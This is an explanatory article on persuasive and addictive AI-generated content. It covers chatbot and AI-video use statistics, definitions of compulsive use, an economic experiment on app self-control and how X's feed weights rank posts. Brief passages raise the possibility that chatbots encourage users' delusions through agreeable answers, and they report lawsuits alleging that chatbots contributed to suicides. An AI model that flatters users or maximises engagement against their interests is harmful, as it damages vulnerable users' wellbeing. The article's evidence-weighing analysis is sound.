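# Persuasive and addictive AI-generated content: compulsive use, harmful behaviour and safeguards

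## Feeds, chatbots and the argument to be tested

Persuasive and addictive AI-generated content is text, images or video that a machine-learning model produces and that holds people's attention, or changes their behaviour, more than they would want. Concern about it grew out of concern about social media, whose critics have long argued that feeds designed to keep people watching work against their users' interests. Two newer kinds of product extended this concern to AI. Chatbots, which reached a mass public with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022, write a separate answer for every user and keep answering as long as the user keeps typing. In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Meta launched apps for scrolling through short videos made entirely by AI models. Families have accused chatbot companies in court of contributing to suicides, and psychologists and economists have tried to measure how these products affect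 ordinary users.

### Three kinds of product

The main feeds on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube consist mostly of videos that people upload. A recommender system, which is software that ranks existing items by each user's predicted response, chooses which videos each person sees but does not alter them. It typically narrows many millions of videos to a short list, estimates how likely the user is to finish, like or share each one, and puts the highest-scoring videos first. The user's response, including swiping away after a second, becomes data for the next round.

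A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. To write a reply, the model takes the conversation so far as its input, computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. Developers also train the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of answers, so its output reads as a response to the user's text rather than a continuation of it. The input includes the user's messages, so the reply fits that conversation, and many products add notes saved from earlier conversations. This is a form of personalisation, which means using a user's data or past conversations to tailor what a product shows or writes to that user.

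Some companies offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters rather than as tools. These companion chatbots can run on the same kind of model as a general assistant. Much of the difference comes from written instructions, usually hidden from the user, that give the character a name, a temperament and a history. The two overlap in practice, because a lonely person can also treat a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a friend.

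Most video models instead start from random visual noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description, until a coherent clip remains. An AI-generated video feed is a scrolling feed whose clips all come from such a model. Axios' *AI video's empty new world* describes the two feeds that made the idea widely known, Meta's Vibes and OpenAI's Sora app. Sora users made and shared short videos starring themselves and any friends who had given permission. Each clip began with one user's request, and other people then watched the same clip. Making a new video for each viewer, as a chatbot writes a new reply, would be a further step.

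A recommender system chooses from existing content, so it can serve a person's tastes only as far as somebody has already made something that suits them. A generative model can make new content, and a chatbot can respond directly to what the user has just typed. Recommender systems also influence what gets made, though more slowly, because human creators see what the systems promote and make more of it. Harmful chatbot conversations are harder for outsiders to study than harmful videos, because researchers can examine a video that a million people have watched, while only the user may have seen the conversation.

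Both processes can run on one screen, as when ChatGPT shows an existing advertisement below a newly generated answer. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), the advertising system uses the current conversation to select a relevant advertisement and, depending on the country and the user's settings, may draw on the person's wider use of the product. OpenAI states that it keeps advertisements and answers separate and that advertising does not influence the answers.

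### How many people use them

OpenAI reported more than 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of August 2026. A month later it reported 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). These are the companies' own counts, and a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses.

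Surveys show that some people use chatbots much more than others. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation. About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, including 12% who used them several times a day and 4% who used them "almost constantly". Forty-four per cent of adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year before.

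Far more adults use chatbots to find information than for comfort or company. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of adults searched for information with a chatbot, 10% turned to one for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Adults under 30 are twice as likely as adults overall to use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

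The numbers are higher still among teenagers and young adults. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI friend rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was middling. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

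A separate survey in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life found a similar figure. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), and most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to than some friends or family members.

Age accounts for part of the gap between a third of young people and 4% of American adults. Geography may too, since Gallup found the least interest in AI among young people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Sampling also matters. Pew's sample represents US adults as a whole, whereas Gallup used nonprobability online samples in 14 of its 16 countries, as the local news site FingerLakes1 noted in *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). People in such samples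 do not have a known chance of being selected, so the percentages are more reliable for the 15,925 respondents than for young people in those countries generally. Using AI "as a companion" also doesn't necessarily mean having a companion app, let alone using one every day.

The available figure for time spent comes from Character.ai, an app for chatting with fictional characters. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said users averaged 80 minutes a day, according to *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, a report by the technology news site The Decoder. The same report gives 95 minutes for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. Character.ai had 20 million monthly users at that point, a small fraction of ChatGPT's audience, so the product with the heaviest companion use is not the one with the most users.

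### The argument in four premises

None of these figures shows that anyone is using a product against their own interest. Eighty minutes a day could be a pleasant hobby. The case for concern needs further steps, which are easier to test one at a time:

1. Systems tuned to engagement favour what keeps people using, even where those people would prefer to use less.
2. Generation and personalisation strengthen that pull.
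3. Such content changes what people do, not only what they think.
4. For some users the influence extends to serious harm.

Engagement here means recorded use of a product, such as watch time, replies, messages sent or return visits, and engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's outputs to increase that use. Nobody disputes that companies can do this; the dispute in premise 1 is about people who would prefer to use less. If someone plans to spend half an hour on an app and spends two hours, their plan has failed. Usage logs alone would look the same if they had planned on two hours, so the premise depends on evidence about what people want. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the danger at Sora's launch, writing that the company felt "trepidation" because social media apps had a history of becoming addictive, and promising to optimise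 for users' long-term satisfaction.

Premise 2 is a comparison, so it could be false even if ordinary feeds are hard to put down. In its favour, AI video costs much less to produce than professional video, and Axios argues that a company able to combine a TikTok-style record of someone's likes with everything that person has told a chatbot would hold "powerful levers" over behaviour. That was a forecast, and no measurements supported it. One reason for doubt, from the same article, is that much of the appeal of online video lies in the bond between creators and their followers, which a synthetic clip may lack. Another is that a recommender system with millions of human-made videos to choose from may already find something close to the best match for most viewers, in which case AI-generated videos would add little.

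Many claims about media influence have failed at premise 3, the step from thought to action. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through a message or conversation, but a change in belief can occur without a change in behaviour. A person may tell a researcher that a chatbot has changed their mind about a charity and still give it nothing. Studies testing this premise therefore have to measure behaviour, such as a donation, a vote or a night's sleep, preferably some time after the conversation.

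Premise 4 concerns a minority of users. It can be true even if most users are unharmed or benefit, so good average outcomes do not refute it. It requires that the product contributed to the harm, and that a person already in crisis would have fared better without the product.

If one of the four premises is false, the others may still hold. A chatbot that nobody had tuned for engagement might still encourage a delusion because its training rewarded agreeable answers. A feed might take up someone's evenings without changing their beliefs. The broadest version of the worry does require all four premises. In that version, the commercial pursuit of attention leads, through increasingly well-tailored content, to people hurting themselves or others.

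### How to read the evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, such as different versions of a chatbot. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, mood, loneliness and every other trait, including those no one thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups comes from the assignment or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce. Trials provide the best evidence on cause, but most last only days or weeks and rely on volunteers, and no ethics board would let researchers try to push a suicidal person towards harm.

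An effect size measures how much an outcome differs between groups. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is a difference in percentage points. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot with a reminder to take a break and another 1,000 use it without one, and 30% of the first group are still chatting after midnight, compared with 36% of the second. Late-night use is 6 percentage points lower with the reminder. It is also a sixth lower, which sounds more impressive, so it helps to check which figure a headline uses. With groups of this size, the margin of error from chance is about 4 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

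Outcomes on a scale, such as loneliness, need another measure, because a gap of half a point means little until one knows how widely people's scores spread. Researchers divide the gap between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of that spread:

standardised difference = (average in group A − average in group B) ÷ standard deviation

If chatbot users average 5.4 on a loneliness scale and a comparison group averages 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2, the standardised difference is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user in this example is at about the 58th percentile of the comparison group, and the two groups overlap almost entirely.

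A product with a small average effect can still cause rare disasters. If a product raised the yearly risk of some grave outcome from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the increase would be a hundredth of a percentage point, and a trial with 1,000 people in each group would probably record no cases. Across a billion users, the same increase would mean 100,000 additional cases a year.

A correlation shows only that two things occur together. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. According to Gault, the researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether other circumstances explain both. Conditions at home are a good candidate for such circumstances. Household finances, safety at home and the relationship with a caregiver had the strongest links to how respondents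 rated their lives, and those who were well off on all three scored 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those who were badly off on all three. A teenager who is unsafe at home may well be unhappy and spend more time on a phone, without the phone causing the unhappiness.

Researchers try to deal with this by statistical adjustment, which in effect compares people whose other circumstances are similar, though it can only account for what a questionnaire asked about. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* reports that, after adjustment, scrolling short videos was the only online activity in the survey associated with lower life ratings. Watching longer videos showed no such link. This is stronger evidence than a raw correlation, and it fits the idea that something about the short-video format does damage, but the same result would appear if unhappy people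 preferred short videos.

Case reports describe one person, or a handful, in detail. A psychiatrist may publish the history of a patient whose delusions grew over weeks of conversation with a chatbot, or a journalist may obtain the transcripts. Such accounts can establish what happened and suggest how, which averages cannot do. They cannot show how common such cases are or what would have happened without the chatbot. More than a billion people use chatbots every week, so many people who have a crisis will have used one shortly before, whether or not it contributed.

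An allegation is one side's claim in a dispute, which no court has yet tested. A complaint against a chatbot company may quote real messages, which are evidence, but the plaintiff's lawyers select them and the company has its own reasons to dispute what they mean. A settlement does not establish whether the allegations are true, because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones.

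## What counts as compulsive use, and how it is measured

Heavy use, such as Character.ai's average of 80 minutes a day, means only that people use a product much more than others do. To test whether products keep people using them against their own wishes, researchers need separate terms for several conditions that people commonly call addiction.

A habit is a pattern in which past use makes further use more likely, and it may be harmless. A self-control problem is a gap between how much people use something and how much they would choose in advance to use it, whether or not the extra use harms them. Compulsive use is use that continues even though the person wants to cut down and is being harmed by it.

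"Problematic use" is the research term for use linked to distress or impairment, which may or may not be a clinical addiction. "Behavioural addiction" means a clinical addiction to an activity rather than a substance. In the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026), a psychiatrist in Bucharest, reserves "addiction" for a severe and persistent pattern with loss of control, tolerance (needing more for the same effect), withdrawal and continued use despite negative consequences.

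"Dependence" has no settled meaning. In pharmacology it refers to the body's adaptation to a drug. Vasiliu uses it for psychological reliance on a chatbot and ranks it as more serious than problematic use, but adds that it need not involve loss of control or clear impairment. This makes the ranking hard to apply.

### The official diagnoses

Psychiatrists work from two main manuals, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5. The ICD-11 includes gaming disorder. Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder* (2026) reproduces the current text, which has three core features:

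- impaired control over gaming, for example over when it starts, how long it lasts and when it stops;
- growing priority for gaming, until it takes precedence over other interests and daily activities;
- continued or escalating gaming despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area. It normally has to last at least 12 months, though a clinician may diagnose sooner if the symptoms are severe and the person meets every other requirement. The definition does not specify a number of hours. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, WHO decided to include the disorder after treatment programmes for people with these problems grew in many parts of the world.

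The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs further research. It proposes nine criteria: preoccupation with games, withdrawal symptoms, tolerance, failed attempts to cut down, loss of other interests, continued play despite known problems, deceiving others about time spent playing, playing to escape a bad mood, and putting a relationship, job or education at risk. A person would have to meet five of the nine within a year and suffer significant impairment or distress. The American Psychiatric Association's *Gaming and Mental Health* (2026) puts the share of people with the disorder at 2–3% worldwide and cautions that it is "not simply a person spending a lot of time gaming".

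In *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, an international survey, experts agreed that some of the DSM-5 criteria lack clinical relevance and may label harmless gaming as a disorder. They thought the ICD-11 guidelines would probably avoid this. Their criticism of DSM-5 matters for AI because researchers have modelled some chatbot questionnaires on its criteria.

Vasiliu notes that neither manual contains a diagnosis for AI use. An earlier fact sheet from the American Psychiatric Association limited the DSM-5 proposal to internet gaming and explicitly excluded social media and general internet use. "AI addiction" is therefore an extension by analogy, and the analogy may or may not prove to be a good one.

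### Three users

An invented example shows how heavy, problematic and compulsive use differ. A woman role-plays with a chatbot character for three hours most evenings. She plans this time, enjoys it, sleeps well and keeps up with her job and her friends. Her use is heavy and probably habitual, but she spends the time she meant to spend, so she has no self-control problem. Her use is not problematic either, because it causes no distress or impairment. If she began to lose clients because of it but stayed content, her use would become problematic but still not compulsive, because she has no wish to cut down. Any definition that relies on the person's own wishes would miss this kind of harm.

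A student spends 50 minutes a night on a companion app. He deletes it every few days, reinstalls it after midnight, and misses morning lectures. His use is compulsive, though he spends only about a quarter as much time on the app as the role-player does. A clinician borrowing the ICD-11 definition would recognise impaired control and persistence despite harm, but would also ask whether the app had displaced his other activities and how many months this had gone on.

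A translator keeps a chatbot open all day for work and grows uneasy when the service goes down. She uses it more than either of the others, but she relies on it the way an office worker relies on email. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, point out that no recognised addiction consists of functional dependence alone. If her own language skills declined through lack of practice, that would be a real loss, but it would be a problem of over-reliance, which treatment for compulsion would not help.

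### Measuring the gap in minutes

Economists have measured self-control problems from behaviour instead of relying only on what people report. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, treat addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. In their model, past use builds up a "habit stock", which makes further use more attractive:

next period's habit stock = ρ × (this period's habit stock + this period's use)

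The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over from one period to the next. The self-control problem is modelled as temptation. Ahead of time, people value an hour on an app at what it is worth to them, but when the hour comes, they choose as if it were worth γ more. They may also underestimate this temptation, in which case they will use their phones more than they predicted. People who foresee at least some of it will want ways to restrain themselves.

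To estimate the model's parameters, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in spring 2020. An app recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. This use averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers then randomised two treatments independently of each other.

In one intervention, participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day compared with the control group. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Without habit formation, use would have returned to normal when the payments stopped, so the slow return gives an estimate of how strongly habits persist.

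The other treatment was a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Nobody was paid to use it, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept those limits until the final weeks, which people without self-control problems would have little reason to do. Use fell by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks. The control group used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. Comparing those 6 minutes with the 24-minute reduction suggests that people underestimated their temptation by about a quarter.

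To see how habit and temptation combine, suppose that a woman would settle at 60 minutes a day without temptation, that temptation directly adds 20 minutes, and that each minute of regular use creates demand for another half-minute. The 20 minutes lead to 10 more, the 10 lead to 5, and so on, until temptation has added 40 minutes in total. She settles at 100 minutes a day, 40% of which is due to self-control problems. But she would say she wants to spend 80 minutes tomorrow, because she already has the habit. The 20-minute gap between her wishes and her behaviour on any one day is therefore half of what temptation has added in the long run. If she underestimates the temptation by a quarter, she will predict that she will spend 95 minutes.

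The same arithmetic produces the study's main result. The estimates imply that each minute of regular use creates a demand for about another 0.49 minutes:

long-run effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − habit feedback) = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

On this estimate, people would use the six apps 31% less (48 of 153 minutes) if they had no self-control problems.

About half of that figure comes from observed behaviour and half from the model. The model also predicts that the time limits should have a larger effect as the old habit fades, but in the experiment their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The surveys also walked participants through setting limits at their ideal level of use, and offering the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect. Other choices lower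 the estimate. It assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and it rises when the researchers reweight the volunteers to resemble American adults.

The effect varied widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Overuse on this scale does not amount to serious harm for most people. The researchers value the loss at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Participants who were paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better, with no detectable change in happiness, depression or anxiety.

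The experiment predates mass-market chatbots and did not include TikTok, so its 31% figure is not an estimate for AI. The same method would work for AI, since it needs only usage records, a temporary payment and a limit that people can choose to set.

### Questionnaires and the spread of prevalence figures

Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that almost all relied on questionnaires, usually given once. Seventeen of the studies took place in China, and 20 used college or university students.

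The resulting estimates of how many people have a problem vary several-fold. Vasiliu describes a cohort of Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13, of whom 17.14% were dependent on AI at the start and 24.19% a semester later. In *Generative AI dependency*, Revesai (2025) found addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 undergraduates surveyed at one university in Zimbabwe. Sun and colleagues placed 5–10% of the American and Chinese adults they studied in a high-risk group. The lowest of these figures is above the usual estimate for gaming disorder, and the highest is more than ten times that estimate. Most of this gap is more likely to come from differences in what researchers counted than from chatbots being that much more addictive than games.

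Some of the spread comes from who answered. A sample of 248 students from one campus would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points even if it had been drawn at random, and students have more reason than most people to use a chatbot every day. In the Chinese cohort, the number of respondents fell from 5,057 to 3,843 between the two surveys. If the adolescents who dropped out were mostly not dependent, the percentage would have risen even if nobody's dependence had changed. Dropout cannot explain the whole increase, because the number of dependent respondents also rose, from about 867 to about 930, but it could explain much of it.

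The choice of cut-off, the questionnaire score at which use counts as a problem, matters as much. Sun and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, and their high-risk group is the one whose members agreed with every item. They set no clinical threshold for this group, and no psychiatrist examined its members.

When a problem is rare, even a good questionnaire will overestimate its prevalence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students have a serious problem, and a scale correctly classifies 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. It will identify 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the other 980. The estimated prevalence will be 11.6%, nearly six times the true figure, and only about one in six of the students identified will have the problem.

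The wording of the items is a further difficulty, because people may agree with them for reasons other than compulsion. Sun and colleagues built their scale, the PUGenAIS-9, by writing items for each of the nine DSM-5 gaming criteria and keeping the best-performing one for each. One item is whether the respondent has "often felt insecure if you couldn't access GenAI" (generative AI). In a gamer, distress without the game may be a sign of withdrawal, but the translator would agree with the item because her deadlines depend on the tool. Another item is about regularly hiding one's use from others, which a student may do because the university forbids chatbots, rather than out of shame, as a gambler hides losses. The contented role-player might well say that she uses AI to take her mind off her problems, as other people use novels.

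Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026), in *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, also drew on internet, smartphone and gaming scales for their questionnaire, which they gave to Turkish undergraduates. Daily users scored higher on all four dimensions, including strong reliance on AI for mental tasks. This could be because frequent use fosters addiction or because the scale partly measures frequent use.

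Some scale developers have adapted the criteria used for conventional addictions. The Generative AI Dependency Scale has 11 items on preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter (2026), in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, explain that its creators dropped tolerance because growing efficiency with an AI tool does not follow the pattern of conventional addictions. Alkan and colleagues tested a Turkish version on 640 people, 48 of whom said they did not use AI.

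Scales with similar names can also measure different things. Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies in their review into three strands: compulsive use, over-reliance on AI for thinking, and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Many of the studies used "dependence", "addiction" and "over-reliance" interchangeably, and one described as a study of "reliance" was about emotional bonds. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* used a scale that covers insecurity without AI, a need for its reassurance, fear of being replaced and pressure to keep up with competitors. Students with higher scores were less inclined to avoid uncomfortable thoughts and feelings, perhaps because they were the ones most engaged in their coursework.

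Comparisons between countries are uncertain even when they use the same scale. Sun and colleagues found that their questionnaire did not work quite the same way in China and the United States, so the same score could reflect different levels of the problem. Americans made up about half of the second survey's respondents but 78% of the high-risk group and 78% of the lowest-risk group. This could happen if Americans were simply more likely to choose the ends of an answer scale.

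### Is this an illness?

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. According to Sun and colleagues, they warn against hastily treating AI use as a pathology, which may trivialise serious addictions. Critics also object to circular research. If researchers assume that an addiction exists, copy the symptoms of a known one and replace "gambling" or "gaming" with "ChatGPT", some respondents will always score highly, and the result will seem to confirm the assumption. Critics want evidence that chatbot use harms people's lives, and so far they have seen little.

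It is also unclear whether heavy reliance on a chatbot is a condition in its own right or a sign of something else. In the PUGenAIS-9 survey, scores rose with stress, loneliness, brooding and symptoms of attention deficit disorder. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests that treating only the chatbot use would not address the main problem.

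Shen (2026), a researcher at the University of British Columbia, agrees that scientists should not pathologise everyday behaviour but argues that leaving real problems undiagnosed is also a mistake. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots with drugs, which many people take without becoming addicted but which others use in ways that ruin their lives. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT. He spent only about two hours a day with them, but his sleep and work suffered. He improved within ten days of replacing them with two sisterly characters.

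The objection is valid for the prevalence figures, because questionnaires that don't establish impairment cannot show that a quarter or a third of young people are ill, but it doesn't show that none of them are. A definition that required impairment, as ICD-11's does, would exclude the role-player and the translator and might still include the student who keeps reinstalling the app.

### Laboratory tests of addiction

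Experiments can address the separate question of whether compulsive use of technology works like a drug addiction. An influential theory holds that addictive drugs gradually strengthen "wanting", the pull towards the drug, while "liking", the pleasure it gives, stays the same or fades. Addicted people and animals also tend to keep seeking a drug after it has lost its value to them, a sign that habit has replaced deliberate choice.

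Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues looked for these signs in TikTok users in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, using a behavioural task rather than brain scans. Participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort, adjusted to their ability, for time on an app. The researchers used a statistical model of those choices to separate general readiness to accept offers, which served as the measure of wanting, from sensitivity to the size of the reward and the effort required.

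In the first experiment, 95 young adults worked to earn time on TikTok in one session and on Netflix in another. They wanted the two about equally. The gap between wanting and liking was larger for TikTok, as the theory predicts for an addictive product, but only because they liked TikTok less.

The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who said they did not. In one condition, the researchers made the app less attractive by removing its colour and sound. People who felt addicted showed no stronger wanting than the others and were no more likely to keep working for this version. They liked the normal app more and lost more enjoyment when it turned grey. This pattern is closer to strong enthusiasm than to addiction, in which pleasure is dulled. In both experiments, none of the three measures rose with scores on the Bergen Social Media Addiction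 Scale, the field's most widely used questionnaire.

These negative results are useful, but some are weak. In the comparison of TikTok with Netflix, the data were only about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In the comparison of wanting between the two groups, they were only about 1.5 times as likely. The measure of wanting may also not have been sensitive enough. Greying and muting the app cut enjoyment by almost a full standard deviation, but willingness to work for it did not change in the sample as a whole. Either nearly everyone acted out of habit, or the measure barely responds to how rewarding an app is. If the measure barely responds, it could easily miss a difference between groups. The participants who felt addicted identified themselves by answering a single statement, and none had a clinical diagnosis. Gunschera and colleagues also did not test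 reactions to cues, such as a notification, or the ability to suppress an impulse. For gaming disorder, the American Psychiatric Association does report patterns of brain activity similar to those in substance addictions.

These findings are compatible with those of the economists, because people can spend more time on an app than they planned through ordinary temptation and habit, without the changes that drugs produce. Gunschera and colleagues suggest that addiction questionnaires may capture distress, a feeling of lost control or difficulty in daily life, all of which deserve help. If the mechanism differs from that of drug addiction, treatments built around complete abstinence may not work.

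## How feeds and chatbots are tuned to hold attention

In the phone-limit experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people used their apps more than they would have chosen to in advance. Ordinary temptation alone could explain that result, whether or not the apps were tuned for engagement. Premise 1 is about whether tuning software for engagement works against people who would prefer to use it less.

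### How a feed ranks posts

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. As X (2026) describes it, the system assembles a feed in these steps:

1. It gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches for posts by strangers that match the user's past behaviour.
2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.
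3. A model estimates how likely this user is to take each of many actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It reduces the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the posts and shows those with the highest scores.

The user's responses then join the history from which the model makes its next estimates. They also supply training data, since such models learn from records of how people engaged in the past, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. Step 4 is a single formula:

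score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × probability that this user takes it)

X added its working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists weights of 20 for copying a post's link, about 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Actions that suggest dislike, such as muting or reporting, have negative weights. A tap on "not interested" counted for −43.2 in August 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who tracks the code.

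The weights apply to predicted probabilities, so one actual reply does not cancel out ten actual likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code, explains that rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. Each second the user is likely to spend on the post also adds 0.004 to the score.

Consider an invented user who wants to see her friends' woodworking and stay out of political arguments. The system is choosing between a friend's photo of a bookshelf and a politician's insult. With the August weights, and only five of the possible actions, the scores might come out like this:

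| Action | Weight | Bookshelf: probability | Bookshelf: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.500 |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| **Score** | | | **0.167** | | **0.404** |

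The insult ranks first because, although she is ten times as likely to like the bookshelf and five times as likely to dismiss the insult, she is also ten times as likely to argue with the politician. If she does argue, her predicted chance of replying to the next insult may rise to 15%, which would add another 0.25 points. Tapping "not interested" has the opposite effect, and once the predicted chance of that tap passes about 1%, the bookshelf ranks first. None of the five terms measures whether she was glad to have seen the post.

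### Do users want what the ranking selects?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

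Participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, well below the usual threshold for a small effect. But they rated the political tweets the algorithm picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, and saw much more anger in them (0.75 standard deviations). The algorithm's political tweets also left people feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents than the chronological ones did.

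Twitter's own randomised tests had already found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with chronological order. Together, the two results suggest that engagement ranking increased the time people spent while adding very little that they said they valued. This supports premise 1 for political content, but only weakly for other content, because users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The survey also covered only which tweets people wanted, not how long they wanted to spend reading them, so it could have missed people who enjoyed every post but regretted the time they spent.

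Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by re-ranking the roughly 20 tweets shown to each person according to their answers. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences therefore has drawbacks too, although a platform with millions of posts to choose from might avoid some of them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study sampled each person's feed at only one moment.

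A later study suggests that replies may cause the mismatch. In autumn 2024, researchers asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and compared their "For You" and "Following" feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but replied to things they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports, yet seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that replies caused the mismatch, but they could have, because a reply counted as much as 27 retweets in Twitter's published 2023 weights, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's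 open source algorithm*.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed to readers of the study that the algorithm had once favoured replies and that the company knew people who replied angrily to posts were shown more posts like them. He said a recent change, which gives extra weight to likely replies to friends' posts, had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. The study's data predate that change. In the code, the change raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other. In the example above, it would raise the bookshelf post's score to 0.317, still below the insult's.

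*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let users choose the values that should order their feeds. The resulting order did not correlate with that of the engagement-based feed. Young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished posts that attract engagement from those that an ideal feed would put first.

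### Scrolling, autoplay and notifications

Ranking determines what comes next, and the interface affects how easy it is to stop. Endless scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page, which removes a natural place to leave. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Notifications bring back people who have already left. Feeds also deliver rewards unpredictably, since most posts are dull, a few are delightful, and users can't tell which swipe will bring the next good one.

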